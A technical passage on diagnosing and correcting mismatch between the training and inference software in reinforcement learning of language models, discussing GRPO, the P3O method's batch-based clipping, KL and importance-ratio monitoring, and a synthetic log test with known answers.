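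Averages can hide differences between the two programs. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports a GRPO run in which the average gap between their log-probabilities was small, but the gap for some tokens was close to 1, so one program gave those tokens about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel. For example, the logarithms of the ratios 1.25 and 0.8 average to zero. The K3 measure avoids this cancellation because it is never negative, and its average for the same two ratios is 0.025.

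The choice of denominator also affects monitoring. When the training software recomputed the old probabilities, two common KL estimates stayed almost flat for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Both compared the current model with the old one as run in the training software, so they left out the mismatch. It is therefore useful to log two ratios separately, one for the mismatch at fixed parameters and one for the change caused by updates.

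The same experiments support filtering on the mismatch alone. Discarding responses by their mismatch ratio gave higher rewards than discarding them by the full ratio to the current model, and adding a cap on each token's mismatch ratio came closest to the mismatch-free run. That combination would be a reasonable starting point for the reasoning traces. *Beyond Precision* cautions that masking and clipping are heuristics and that training can still collapse over long runs, so a short trial is not enough to validate a filter.

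**Gradient spikes.** Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe four failed GRPO runs in which Qwen3-14B-Base was being trained to solve problems with tools. The gradient norms suddenly exploded and the model collapsed. Runs with only one update per batch failed too, so the researchers suspected the software rather than the algorithm.

Gradient spikes can come too late to be a useful warning. In the GRPO experiments on mismatch, when the training software recomputed the probabilities, reward began to fall before the spike. With recorded probabilities, reward fell without a comparable spike in the loss. The most direct check is to generate responses to problems outside the training set with the deployment software at regular intervals, and grade them.

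### Letting the batch set the cap

Fakoor and colleagues replace the fixed clipping range with a number calculated from each batch. Their method, P3O, is an adaptation of an algorithm that Fakoor and two co-authors developed in 2019 for games and simulated robots. For all the tokens in a batch, they calculate the effective sample size as a share,

e = (average of ρ_t)² / (average of ρ_t²).

Each token's score then gets the weight min(ρ_t, e), and a KL penalty toward the logging policy gets the weight 1 − e. Suppose a batch has ten tokens, nine with a ratio of 1 and one with a ratio of 4. The average ratio is 1.3 and the average squared ratio is 2.5, so e is 0.68. All ten tokens get a weight of 0.68, and the penalty gets 0.32. One unusual token therefore lowers the weight on every token's score and strengthens the penalty. If every ratio is 1, the update is the same as GRPO's.

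This rule depends on how uneven the token ratios are, not on how variable the whole-response weights are. For the reasoning traces, e would be about 0.999 and the method would barely respond, even though their effective sample size as whole responses is 0.03%. Fakoor and colleagues note that length by itself does not lower e, which they consider useful. It is useful for a token-level update, but it also means that e can't be used to judge whether a whole-response estimate is reliable.

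P3O showed its clearest benefit over GRPO when Qwen3-8B-Base was trained in 16-bit precision on responses generated in 8-bit precision. The two methods reached almost the same peak training reward, 0.550 for P3O and 0.542 for GRPO. GRPO's reward then fell below 0.1, while P3O's stayed above 0.49 until the end of the run. After 30 iterations, the model trained with GRPO solved 0.2% of AIME 2024 problems and the one trained with P3O solved 17.3%, compared with 7.7% before this training. But GRPO had no separate correction for the precision mismatch, and each method had only one run.

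P3O did not always outperform GRPO. In a test on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, P3O's final training reward was 0.510, while GRPO's ranged from 0.196 to 0.514 depending on the clipping range. The best GRPO run also beat P3O on all five benchmarks when responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long. P3O's main advantage was that it avoided a bad clipping range without a search. Both methods collapsed when the researchers generated responses at a temperature of 0.6 but recorded probabilities that did not reflect that temperature.

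Fakoor and colleagues also list two ways in which e can be misleadingly high. If every ratio is 0.5, e is still 1, because it measures only how uneven the ratios are. e can also be high because a batch contains none of the rare tokens with very large ratios. They therefore use e to set the cap and the penalty, not as a guarantee that the two models are close.

### A test with a known answer

A synthetic log can test the code and the choice of unit before either is used on real data. Each response has T tokens, each A or B. The old model picks A with probability 0.5, and the new model picks it with probability (1 + √δ)/2, which makes the per-token divergence exactly δ. The reward is 1 if more than half the tokens are A, so the binomial distribution gives the true average reward. The table uses the lengths and divergences of the two cases.

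| | 80 tokens, δ = 0.002 | 8,000 tokens, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| True average for the new model | 0.614 | 0.998 |
| No weight | 0.456 | 0.496 |
| Whole-response weight | 0.614 | 0.998 |
| Standard error of that estimate with 5,000 responses | 0.010 | 0.77 |
| Whole-response weight capped at 2 | 0.605 | 0.216 |
| Geometric mean | 0.457 | 0.496 |
| Token-ratio surrogate | 0.615 | 1.62 |

The estimates in the table are averages over many logs, so the test involves generating several hundred logs of 5,000 responses each and running them through the same code that will process the real data. The average and spread of the results should match the table. At 80 tokens, the exact weight and the surrogate are both accurate. At 8,000 tokens, the exact weight is right on average but far too noisy to use, and the surrogate gives an impossible success rate.

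The test also works for training, with the new model's probability of A as the only parameter. At 80 tokens, the token-ratio gradient is 7.1 and the true gradient is 6.9, but at 8,000 tokens they are 71 and 1.3. The token-ratio gradient still points in the right direction, but it is about 55 times too large. A reward that depends on the tokens in a more complicated way could also reverse the direction, so the synthetic reward should resemble the real one where possible.

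The last step is to add a deliberate mistake and see whether the checks detect it. If the 80-token log records the old model's probability of A as 0.51 instead of 0.50, the average weight drops to 0.96. With 5,000 responses in the log, that is more than six standard errors below 1, so the check on the mean weight should fail.
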